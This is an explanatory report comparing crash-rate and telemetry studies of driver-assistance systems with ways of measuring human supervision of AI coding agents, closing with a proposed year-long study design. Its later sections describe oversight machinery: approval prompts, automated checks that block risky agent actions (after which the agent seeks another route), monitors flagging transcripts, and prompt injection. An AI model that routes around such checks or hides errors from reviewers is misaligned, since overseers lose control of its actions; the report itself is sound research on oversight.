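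The result depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01. With a ratio above about 2.9, Autopilot would have no advantage even in early 2021. Higher values are plausible. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) reports that American interstates accounted for 26% of miles but only 10% of crashes in 2021, which implies a ratio of 3.2. Tesla's later data for manual driving imply about 3.5. However, some roads with 55 mph limits have junctions, so the right ratio for Goodall's definition of a freeway is probably lower than either. The adjustment is good evidence that road type explains most of the published gap, but it can't show whether Autopilot itself made driving safer.

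Goodall also adjusted the crash rates to match the age mix of all American drivers, which raised them by about 11%. Tesla owners were concentrated between 50 and 70, and few were under 25, the group with the most crashes per mile. The adjustment matters for comparisons with the national average, but it barely affects the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall had to assume the same ages for both.

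### Tesla's tables for European regulators

Tesla's application for European approval includes crashes and miles for each type of road, which the quarterly reports lacked. These figures cover North America from January to October 2025. A collision is classed as major if an airbag or similar restraint deploys.

| Road | FSD: major collisions per million miles | Manual: major collisions per million miles | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles |
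|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 63.1% | 45.7% |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 22.1% | 33.0% |
| Local | 0.597 | 0.999 | 4.3% | 11.3% |
| All | 0.200 | 0.507 | 100% | 100% |

Overall, the FSD rate is 61% lower. Applying the manual mix of roads to the FSD rates gives

$$0.457 \times 0.118 + 0.100 \times 0.144 + 0.330 \times 0.383 + 0.113 \times 0.597 \approx 0.262$$

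This is 48% below the manual rate. Road type therefore explains some of the difference, but much less than it did for Autopilot, partly because drivers now use FSD widely on city streets.

The remaining 48% difference still does not isolate the effect of FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. The FSD figures also come only from cars with its newest hardware, while the manual figures include older cars. People who buy FSD may also differ from other owners. The FSD rate reflects the system and a supervising driver together, so it leaves out crashes that the driver prevented by taking over.

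These comparisons are much more informative than Tesla's headline figure. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion FSD miles, or one every 5.3 million. Electrek reports that Tesla compares this with one every 660,000 miles for the average American driver, which makes FSD look eight times as safe. FSD looks about 2.5 times as safe when compared with manually driven Teslas, and about 1.9 times as safe after the adjustment for roads.

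Much of the eightfold gap between Teslas using FSD and the American average comes from how Tesla counts crashes rather than from FSD. Tesla calculates the American average from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, and it counts every vehicle involved. It counts its own cars only if a restraint, such as an airbag, deployed. A two-car crash in which one car is towed and no restraint deploys could add two vehicles to the national figure, but a Tesla in the same crash would add nothing to Tesla's count of major collisions.

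### Checking crash rates without the manufacturer's telemetry

Cicchino, at IIHS, used police crash reports from 17 states instead of manufacturers' crash counts. She matched the reports with lists of which Nissans and BMWs had partial automation, and estimated mileage from odometer readings. She looked at rear-end and lane-departure crashes, the two kinds that partial automation is most likely to prevent.

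Nissan Rogues with partial automation had lower crash rates on limited-access roads than Rogues with crash-avoidance features alone. But their rates were also lower on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom have used the system. This suggests the buyers or the cars differed in some other way. BMWs with partial automation had no significant advantage in lane-departure crashes.

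The check on slow roads is a good way to expose differences between buyers, and Tesla's comparisons include nothing like it. The method's weakness is that police reports do not show whether the system was on. If owners used it for a small part of their motorway driving, as GM's customers did, even a real benefit would be hard to detect in the car's overall crash rate.

### What regulators require

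In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving Level 2 systems or more automated ones. The resulting list of incidents helps investigators find dangerous patterns, but it doesn't include how far people drove with each system on. Without that distance, nobody can calculate a crash rate or the share of driving done with assistance.

The analyst Sam Abuelsamid told St. John and Householder in October 2026 that there was little real regulation of driver-assistance systems in the United States. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the federal government was drafting requirements in July, but these concern how autonomous vehicles behave, not how people use Level 2 systems.

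In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell such a system, which has affected what the public can see. FSD did not fit the UN regulation on driver assistance, partly because Tesla wanted to let drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera monitored them, so Tesla had to request exemptions and justify them with evidence. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, spent several months auditing the collision data with Tesla. EU-wide approval was still contested in July 2026, when a Swedish authority recommended voting against it unless Tesla stopped FSD from exceeding speed limits, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026).

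An audit can confirm that the crash and mileage counts are correct, but it doesn't make the drivers or conditions comparable. Goodall recommends that companies also publish anonymized information about drivers and about system use on different roads, along with a consistent definition of a crash.

### Combining telemetry with video

Telemetry is much better for studying rare events. In the second GM study, 19 of 248,883 takeover requests ended with the car stopped in its lane, or about one in 13,000. MIT's 14 Super Cruise volunteers had 265 system-initiated disengagements. At GM's rate, a sample of that size would have about a 2% chance of containing even one such stop.

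Telemetry also covers people who would never volunteer to be filmed, including the roughly one in four owners who don't use the system. With data from thousands of cars, researchers can also compare trips by the same car. In the first GM study, they matched stretches driven with Super Cruise to stretches the same car drove without it, on the same road and at a similar time of day. Harder braking was 1.7 times as likely without Super Cruise. This comparison removes many differences between roads and owners, though people may still have switched the system off when traffic looked difficult.

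Video is better than telemetry for explaining what happened. GM's cars were more likely to brake hard after takeover requests away from exits than in matched driving without Super Cruise. The telemetry did not show whether the driver or the car was braking, but a pedal camera would. Only a view of the driver can show whether someone who got no alerts was watching the road or had just learned to avoid the alerts.

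A combined study could use telemetry from the whole fleet and cameras in a few hundred cars. Suppose the video shows that 70% of attention reminders to heavy users are genuine lapses, compared with 50% of those to light users. Heavy users receive 60% of the reminders in the camera cars but only 30% in the fleet. The video alone would give a figure of 62%, while weighting by the fleet's mix gives

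$$0.3 \times 70\% + 0.7 \times 50\% = 56\%$$

The weighting corrects for how much volunteers use the system, but not for other ways they may differ from people who refuse a camera.

The cameras should save short clips around alerts and hard braking, and also at random moments, like SHRP 2's baselines. Goodall suggests this kind of random sampling, which would need far less storage than filming everything and intrude less on privacy.

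Manufacturers could also measure the effect of an update much better than MIT could with its two Volvos. A company could send new software to a random half of 5,000 cars and wait a month before updating the rest. If use varied between drivers with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the company could measure the difference in average use to within about 1.4 points. Cameras in some cars from each half would show whether drivers were also watching the road less.

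## Which driving measures carry over to software agents

Companies that run software agents collect data much as carmakers do from connected cars. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an early study of such data, covers millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When customers had built Claude into their own software, the researchers saw only separate tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message). A carmaker would have the same problem if its data included every use of the brake but not the trip it belonged to.

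Researchers have not agreed on what an agent is, as Anthropic points out, let alone on how to measure delegation to one. The equivalents in this table are therefore proposals, not an established standard:

| Driving measure | Proposed equivalent | Match | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of assisted miles | Share of the work the agent does | Partial | Work has no unit like the mile |
| Eligible miles | Work the agent could do well enough | Partial | "Well enough" depends on the user |
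| Driver-initiated disengagement | Person interrupts the agent | Close | A person takes control back from a working system |
| System-initiated disengagement | Agent stops before finishing | Partial | A stopped agent can usually wait, but a car keeps moving |
| Request to intervene | Question or approval prompt | Partial | Most are routine and few are urgent |
| Takeover time | Time until the person responds | Failure | Delay is often harmless |
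| Glance | Looking at the agent's work in progress | Failure | The person can check the work later |

### One coding session, several shares

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add an export function to a program, and the session lasts an hour:

| Minutes | What happens | Agent's steps | Person's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Person writes the request | 0 | 1 |
| 5–20 | Agent reads files and writes code, then asks about a file format | 30 | 0 |
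| 20–30 | Question waits while the person is in a meeting | 0 | 0 |
| 30–32 | Person answers | 0 | 1 |
| 32–41 | Agent continues until the person interrupts | 15 | 0 |
| 41–60 | Person rewrites part of the code, runs the tests and accepts the result | 0 | 3 |

The agent wrote 400 lines of code. The person kept 240 of them and added 60, so the finished function has 300 lines.

| Unit | Calculation | Agent's share |
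|---|---|---|
| Steps | 45 / 50 | 90% |
| Session time | 24 / 60 minutes | 40% |
| Time when either was working | 24 / 50 minutes | 48% |
| Accepted lines | 240 / 300 | 80% |

Unlike shares of miles and driving time, these shares cannot be converted into one another, because a step has no fixed size. If the logger counted the person's rewriting as 15 edits instead of one step, the agent's share of steps would fall from 90% to 70%.

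An agent's share of session time falls when it works faster, even if it produces the same code. Doubling its speed would cut its work from 24 minutes of a 60-minute session to 12 minutes of a 48-minute session, lowering its share from 40% to 25%. Of these units, accepted lines best show where the finished code came from, but they don't show who decided what to build. They also miss work that produces no code, such as finding out that a reported fault doesn't exist.

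*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a proposal for tracking how far AI companies have automated their own research, recommends using several metrics because no single one tracks this perfectly. OpenAI does so in its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which covers agent use, researchers' time, lines of code changed and experiments.

Several agents can also work for one person at once. A driver can accumulate at most 60 assisted minutes in an hour, but if the programmer ran four agents for 24 minutes each, the agents would work for a total of 96 minutes, or 160% of the session. This is a practical problem, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions. One solution would be to report agent-hours and person-hours separately rather than as one percentage.

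Studies of software agents also face the choice between pooling miles and averaging drivers. Anthropic sampled its customers' traffic by tool call, so an agent that makes a thousand small edits counts a thousand times as much as one that sends a single message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, but its share of agents or users could be much smaller.

### Over 90% of the code and 26% of the research

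Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). The figure comes from the company's filing for its stock-market listing, which LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) describes. In August, Claude "led" only 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by KSL.

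| | Code figure | Research figure |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Code contributions that Claude wrote | Research and development work that Claude led |
| Denominator | All the company's code contributions | All the AI research and development work measured |
| What counts | Writing the code, even under close direction | Completing most of a task from a high-level request |
| Result | Over 90% | 26% |

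The word "led" comes from a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The paper proposes a list of the tasks in AI research, modelled on an American database of job tasks. The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, AI leads, and the person supervises, corrects and approves its work.

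A programmer who specifies each function in detail and has Claude write it adds to the 90% but not to the 26%. If level 3 also counts, the research figure rises above 90% too, so most of the gap seems to come from how independently Claude must work for the work to count. The share in Russell and colleagues' study similarly depended on whether driving counted as assisted with one feature on or only with both.

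Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the research figure as one of three measures meant to let outsiders follow AI development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how the company calculated it. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated the work was.

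This is a reasonable way to cover a lot of varied work, but Epoch AI describes its own ratings on the scale as quite subjective. A Claude evaluator may also overrate Claude, and it may miss decisions that people made in conversation and never wrote down. Claude's share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, but because of the cut-off at level 4, some of this rise could come from many tasks moving from just below that level to just above it.

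The code figure has a problem that assisted miles hardly have, because agents can greatly enlarge the total. Daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level, which TecStudio calls a 45-fold rise in productivity. Suppose an engineer still writes as much code by hand as in 2024, and Claude writes everything else. Claude's share would be

$$\frac{45 - 1}{45} \approx 98\%$$

although the engineer had handed over none of the old work. The extra code may be valuable, but its volume does not show how valuable, so a 45-fold rise in code is not a 45-fold rise in useful work.

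IT之家 compares the automation scale to the levels used for self-driving cars. The comparison shows that responsibility can shift by degrees, but the level numbers do not match. At Epoch AI's level 4, a person still supervises and corrects the work, which is closer to the driver's role in a Level 2 car than in a Level 4 one. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the work measured, so the 26% should not be read as the "driverless" part of Anthropic's research.

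SAE International's levels depend on a feature's design, while Anthropic's study of agents treats autonomy as the combined result of the model, the user and the product. The same agent can therefore work almost alone for one person and under close direction for another. Anthropic cites a framework by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) that defines five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. This framework is closer to SAE's levels in one useful respect, because it specifies what the person has to do.

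### What work is eligible

A mile of driving is eligible if the driver could have switched the system on. An agent will attempt almost any task, so it is more useful to count a task as eligible if the agent would do it well enough. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic weighted each occupation's tasks by their importance and by Claude's success rate to estimate how much of the occupation Claude could perform.

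Suppose a job consists of three tasks that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of its importance, and an agent succeeds at them 90%, 60% and 0% of the time. The weighted estimate is

$$0.5 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 0\% = 63\%$$

Under a stricter rule that requires at least 80% reliability, only the task that makes up 50% of the job would count as eligible. If the agent does 30% of the job, its share of eligible work is 48% by the weighted estimate and 60% by the stricter rule.

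The success rate an agent needs before a task counts as eligible depends on how easy its mistakes are to find. A 60% success rate may be fine for code that automatic tests can check in a minute, but useless for legal advice that takes a lawyer all day to verify. The set of eligible tasks also changes with each new model, as eligible miles did when Volvo's software became able to steer through more curves.

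Anthropic argues that people give agents less freedom than the models can handle. It cites an estimate by the research organization METR that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But in Claude Code, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it next stops, half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes.

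The comparison between METR's five hours and the length of an agent's turn is weak evidence, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. The five hours are how long a person would take to do the task, while a turn measures how long the agent runs. A user may also have good reasons not to hand over a five-hour task that the agent will fail half the time.

### Interruptions and questions

Interrupting an agent is much like braking to end adaptive cruise control. In both cases, the person steps in while the system is working, and the log records who acted. Anthropic found that people with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

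Claude Code can also stop by itself to consult the user. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why people interrupted | Share | Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To add technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
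| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague request | 13% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| They changed the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

People who interrupted the agent because they had enough help, or wanted to do the next step themselves, resemble drivers who take over because their exit is coming up. So counting every interruption as a failure would be as misleading as counting every disengagement as one. Claude inferred these reasons from the sessions, so they have the same weakness as motives that researchers infer from a car's sensors.

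Anthropic interprets the rise from 5% to 9% as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent actively. Longer turns could produce the same rise, because they leave more time for an interruption. If experienced users' turns lasted 1.84 times as long and they interrupted at the same rate per minute, the chance of an interruption would be

$$1 - 0.95^{1.84} \approx 9\%$$

Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks. An interruption rate does not count mistakes that nobody noticed, and the same gap weakened the 2019 Autopilot study.

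Within Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. This drop alone could reflect better agents or more passive users. Better agents are the more likely explanation because Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, though Claude judged which tasks succeeded.

Claude's own stops are a looser match for system-initiated disengagements. Stopping for missing credentials resembles Super Cruise reaching the end of its mapped roads, because the system cannot continue alone. But when Claude stops to offer a choice of approaches, it may be able to continue, and it stops because the decision belongs to the user.

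Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than people's interruptions did. More frequent requests for help would usually be a sign of a worse car, but in an agent they may mean that it recognizes when a request is unclear. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. Researchers also have to distinguish turns that end with a question from those that end because the task is finished.

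### Approval prompts and hands on the wheel

At the time of the autonomy study, Claude Code by default required approval before running commands or changing files. These prompts are more like Tesla's reminders to hold the wheel than an urgent request to take control, because they come often and a small action dismisses them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

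Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the approval rate at 93%, but careful and careless users can both have that rate. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times and 70 of the actions are harmful. A careful user who rejects exactly those 70 has a 93% approval rate, and so does a careless user who rejects 70 actions at random and catches about five of the harmful ones.

Users can also let the agent run without manual approval, which resembles choosing to drive hands-free. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. The company attributes the increase to growing trust, and partly to users changing the default settings to suit themselves.

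Individual users may change less than the increase implies. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Comparing the same people's early and late sessions would be a fairer test.

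Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that an automated check will now review each action for most users. The check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones, in which case Claude looks for another route. Approval counts from before and after this change will differ even if users are equally attentive.

When an automatic check blocks a software agent's action, no control passes to a person. The nearest driving equivalent is automatic emergency braking, and a researcher who counted each block as a disengagement would greatly overstate how often people intervened. On Anthropic's main internal platform, a similar system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August. The programmer Simon Willison considers such checks better than constantly asking people to approve actions, which he thinks will not make them behave safely.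 He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

### When the person can leave

Takeover time matters in driving because danger grows while the driver reacts. When a software agent has already stopped to wait for an answer, the delay mostly measures whether the person was available, and a quick answer may only mean that they did not read the question properly. In the worked session, the agent's question waited ten minutes while the programmer was in a meeting, and nothing went wrong.

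How quickly a person intervenes matters if the agent is doing damage, for example by deleting the wrong files. But the agent may not have requested help, because it has not recognized the problem, and then there is no request from which to measure response time. A better measure would be exposure time, a proposed term for the time from a harmful action until someone stops it or repairs the damage.

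Glance measures don't carry over either, for a related reason. A programmer can leave the room while an agent works and read every changed line afterwards, whereas a driver who looks away can't go back and correct the steering over the last mile. That programmer may supervise the work much better than someone who watched text scroll past for half an hour, but eye tracking would rank the person who watched higher.

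The proposed substitute is to record whether the person examined the result before it took effect, and for how long. If someone accepts 400 new lines of code after 20 seconds, that is strong evidence that they did not read them all. A longer viewing time is weaker evidence of care, since the code may just have been open on the screen.

Software can also do part of the checking. At Anthropic, monitoring systems flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further examination, and only about 50 of the most important reach human reviewers, according to IT之家. A study that observed only people would miss most of this supervision.

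Data from customers' software are harder still to interpret. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, which inflates these estimates, but they also leave out any later review by customers that Anthropic cannot see.

Reviewing an agent's work later is useful only if someone can still correct its mistakes. A programmer can restore an old version of a file, but cannot recall an email that a customer has read. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million. Anthropic could not distinguish real actions from tests, so some of these may have been simulated.

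Researchers should therefore report supervision of irreversible actions separately. A person who reviewed every reversible action in that sample but none of the irreversible ones would still have an overall review rate of 99.2%.

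## How an instrumented study of software-agent users could be run

Researchers have recorded people's screens as they worked with AI assistants, and companies have kept months-long logs of how staff use agents. But the recordings cover at most a few dozen hours per person, and the logs do not show what the person is doing. A study comparable to the long driving studies would need both kinds of data on the same people.

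### Recordings and logs so far

In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues had programmers label their own behaviour. Each spent up to 20 minutes on a task with an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. They then watched a recording of their session and chose an activity for each segment. Activities specific to Copilot, such as checking or editing its suggestions, took up 51.5% of the average session, nearly double the estimate from existing measures. Logs miss much of this time because people often check a suggestion after accepting it. The 51.5% doesn't measure how much work Copilot did for them.

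In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each of 246 real tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed it had cut their time by 20%. The slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current agents. Still, the gap between measured and estimated time is a good reason to record what users do as well as ask them about it.

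In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers use agents on tasks the developers had chosen. Nine, all working within their expertise, carefully reviewed every change. But the researchers were on a video call asking questions, which may have made the developers more careful, just as an observer in a car might affect a driver.

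Working code does not show that the developer who used an agent to build it understands it. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) asked ten developers to explain what they had built with an agent. One developer's code passed 112 of 136 tests, but the developer scored 0 out of 14 for understanding.

Much larger studies rely on logs. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimated that early adopters at Microsoft completed 24% more code changes than they would have without the agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and corrected or objected to its output in another 45.7%. *Evolving with AI* (2026) combined editor logs with a survey. AI users reported little change apart from higher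 productivity, but the logs showed more editing and more context switching.

| Study | People | Material | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | 21 | About 4 hours of screen video, plus Copilot logs | 3,137, by participants, using 12 activities |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 | 143 hours of labelled screen video, 84 of them analysed | By paid annotators, using 27 categories |
| Huang and colleagues | 13, plus 99 surveyed | 45 minutes of observation each | Themes, by researchers |
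| Qiao and colleagues | 10 | Up to 2 hours 15 minutes of screen video each | 14 activities, by two researchers |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Tens of thousands | About four months of tool logs, plus staff records | None from video |
| Baumann and colleagues | Users of 700+ code repositories | Almost 18,000 sessions | By language models, checked against people |
| *Evolving with AI* | 800, plus 62 surveyed | Two years of editor logs, 151 million events | None from video |

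Researchers have also tried eye tracking. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used it to study how people review code labelled as AI-written. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype tool that uses a webcam to estimate which lines of code someone looks at. The paper has no participant results, and the team has not yet tested how well the tool identifies individual lines during natural reading.

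### A design for a year-long study

The following design is a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its steps separately, but none of these studies combines them.

| Step | Driving lesson | Tried in these studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Invite people at random from everyone eligible | Owners recruited through Tesla forums were probably enthusiasts | Partly: Microsoft knew who was eligible, but collected only logs |
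| Record a period before the agent arrives | EuroFOT could compare the same drivers with and without ACC | Yes, in logs |
| Record all tools | A car's logger covers manual driving too | Yes, on short paid tasks |
| Sample clips at random and around interruptions | The 2019 Autopilot study examined only disengagements | No |
| Use a written codebook and two annotators | People can agree on most frames but not on the rare glances away | Yes |
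| Follow people for a year | Use fell over four weeks in Volvos but rose over months in euroFOT | Yes, in editor logs |

The study would follow 120 people in 20 teams, drawn at random from several employers and occupations, including people who never open the agent. Huang and colleagues instead emailed their survey to 4,141 people who had been active on AI-related projects, and 6% responded. This is a reasonable way to find experienced users, but it would estimate average use poorly. Employers could supply total agent use for all eligible staff, without names, so that researchers could check whether volunteers used the agent unusually heavily.

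### The month before the agent

The baseline would last a month. Half the teams, chosen at random, would then get the agent, and the other half would get it a month later. During that second month, researchers could compare teams with and without the agent in the same season, which euroFOT could not do.

Whole teams should start together because colleagues may influence one another. At Microsoft, the odds that an engineer would try GitHub's command-line agent were 216% higher when more than a quarter of colleagues under the same senior manager were using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues could not tell influence from the tendency of similar people to work together, but either would make teammates alike. With teams of six and a modest correlation of 0.1 between teammates, the 120 people would be worth about 80 independent ones:

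$$\frac{120}{1 + (6-1) \times 0.1} = 80$$

Taking agents away from people who already use them works badly. METR (2026) describes a trial in which 57 developers submitted tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. When surveyed, 30% to 50% of the developers admitted withholding tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. An instrumented study of agent users therefore needs workplaces that have not yet introduced agents, which may be easier to find outside software.

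Researchers must also record which AI tools people have during the baseline. Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot in their code editors for years, so their 13-week baseline excluded command-line agents but still included AI.

### Recording the person and the agent

A screen recorder can capture work in any program, including work done without AI or with a rival company's agent. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), researchers built one that saved each mouse and keyboard action with a screenshot. They hired three qualified workers per task and let them use any tools. Software then merged repetitive actions, which reduced the average recording from 5,831 actions to 981.

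Screen video is not enough when agents work in the background. Some of METR's participants found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. The study should also collect each agent's log and synchronize all the data, as MIT did with its cameras and CAN data.

Screen recording would run for two randomly chosen weeks in each of five months: the baseline month and the first, third, sixth and twelfth months with the agent. Logs would run throughout. From each recorded month, researchers would draw four random two-minute clips per person, including time when no agent was running. Once the agent had arrived, they would add four clips around interruptions, approvals and accepted results. That gives

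$$120 \times (5 \times 4 + 4 \times 4) = 4{,}320 \text{ clips}$$

or 144 hours of video, almost exactly what Becker and colleagues had labelled. Only the random clips can show how common a behaviour is. With 480 per recorded month, the margin for a behaviour seen in 10% of clips would be about three percentage points, or slightly more because one person's clips tend to be alike.

Random selection would also avoid a problem in Becker and colleagues' data. Their annotators began with the shortest recordings, and many developers did not record small changes made after a review, so the estimates of how people spent their time may be biased.

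Neither kind of clip reliably reveals mistakes that nobody noticed. To find those, experts could review a random sample of the agent's work after people had accepted it. Suppose people caught 60 serious errors in that work before accepting it, and an expert later finds another 40. A log of interruptions might contain many of the 60 but none of the 40. People would have missed at least 40% of the errors, and possibly more, because the expert will overlook some too.

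### What annotators would label

The codebook could start from existing lists of categories. Mozannar and colleagues tested theirs in pilots until participants stopped needing new ones, and Qiao and colleagues usefully separate watching an agent work from reviewing its output.

Both lists allow only one activity at a time, which does not suit agents that run in the background. The proposed codebook would have separate tracks for the user and each agent. If an agent runs tests while the user reads email, the annotator would label the agent as working and the user as doing something else. The annotator would also note whether the user checked the result before or after accepting it. In Mozannar and colleagues' sessions, people went on to edit 53% of the suggestions they had accepted intending to check later, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

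Researchers would need participants' help to assign some labels. A person looking at a page of code may be reviewing it or thinking about something else, so participants would explain a few clips on the same day, while they still remember them. After some tasks, they would also explain the finished work, as participants did in Qiao and colleagues' study.

Two people should independently label a fifth of the clips. Qiao and colleagues did the same with their video and reached 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa. The proposed study should report alpha separately for each activity, because typing is much easier to recognise than careful reading. Annotators should not know which month a clip comes from, for the same reason that the Utah team taped over the automation icons.

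### Confidential work and colleagues on screen

Huang and colleagues struggled to find experienced developers who could show them work tasks. Baumann and colleagues used only public repositories, and still ran software to remove names, email addresses and access keys from the conversations. Albarazi and colleagues' tool keeps recordings on the user's computer by default and saves no webcam video, but the recordings may still contain sensitive code and conversations.

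Recordings of private work are safest inside the employer's network, but that is also where a manager could most easily access them. The study could store encrypted recordings there and give only the independent research team the key. Annotators would work on site, and only labels and summaries would leave, much as L3Pilot's partners shared summaries instead of detailed data.

Colleagues' messages and faces will also appear on participants' screens. A label on a car window can warn a passenger, but a colleague in another office may not know about the study. For email, chat and call programs, the recorder should by default save only the program's name and how long it was open. This would miss instructions given to an agent in a team chat, which researchers should record only if everyone in the chat consents.

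Participants also need a pause button, and researchers should report how much time it removes. Suppose participants paused 15% of the sampled moments and reviewed the agent's work in 70% of the rest. The true share could be anywhere from

$$0.85 \times 70\% \approx 60\% \quad \text{to} \quad 60\% + 15\% = 75\%$$

depending on what they did while the recorder was off.

### Employers who could read the results

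Murphy-Hill and colleagues linked engineers' tool use to staff records on seniority and length of service. This helped them study who adopts agents, but an employer could use the same data to judge individuals. Before researchers recruit participants, employers should agree in writing not to use the study in appraisals. Researchers should not tell managers which employees declined to take part or dropped out. They also should not publish results for very small groups, because a manager could easily guess who was in them.

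Independent researchers should also have the right to publish whatever they find. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their employer sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and that this may have influenced their questions and interpretation.

### Effects of recording and of updates

People may check an agent's work more carefully when they know someone may watch. To test this, researchers could run the recorder only in randomly chosen weeks, then use the logs to compare interruptions, approvals and how long people took to accept work in recorded and unrecorded weeks. This would be a much better test than the 100-Car study's comparison of early and later driving, but it would still miss any effect of knowing that the logs were part of a study.

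Agents will certainly change over a year. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Baumann and colleagues that 44% of agent-written code survived into the saved project, based on 6,000 sessions. The figure is 59% with almost 18,000 sessions. Better agents, different users or a change in the calculation could each explain the rise.

Researchers should log the model, software version and permission settings for every session. They could ask employers to give half the teams major updates a few weeks early. They could also run a fixed set of tasks before and after each update to measure changes in the agent itself. Some changes will be beyond the researchers' control. Murphy-Hill and colleagues analysed data only up to 29 April 2026 because Microsoft announced soon afterwards that it would withdraw most engineers' Claude Code licences. In later data, engineers forced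 to switch tools would have looked like willing adopters.

### What a vendor could add

| Question | Vendor's logs | Direct observation |
|---|---|---|
| How often do people interrupt the agent? | Precise, across many users | Rough, from few people |
| Why do they interrupt? | Inferred from what they type | Explained by the participant |
| How much work do they do without the agent? | Mostly invisible | Visible |
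| Do they read the result? | Time open, at best | Scrolling, testing and perhaps gaze |
| How often does an agent do serious damage? | Measurable if the damage is logged | Probably too rare to appear |

An employer would have to supply the list of people who could use the agent but do not, because a vendor may know only who has an account.

Clips and the vendor's logs would be most useful together. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 65% of the agent's code survived in sessions where the agent wrote almost all the saved code, compared with 56% where people wrote some of it too. They point out that the agent's code may have been better in those sessions, or users may have examined it less. Clips of people deciding what to keep would help separate these explanations, and researchers could then use the logs to measure how common such sessions are among all the vendor's customers.
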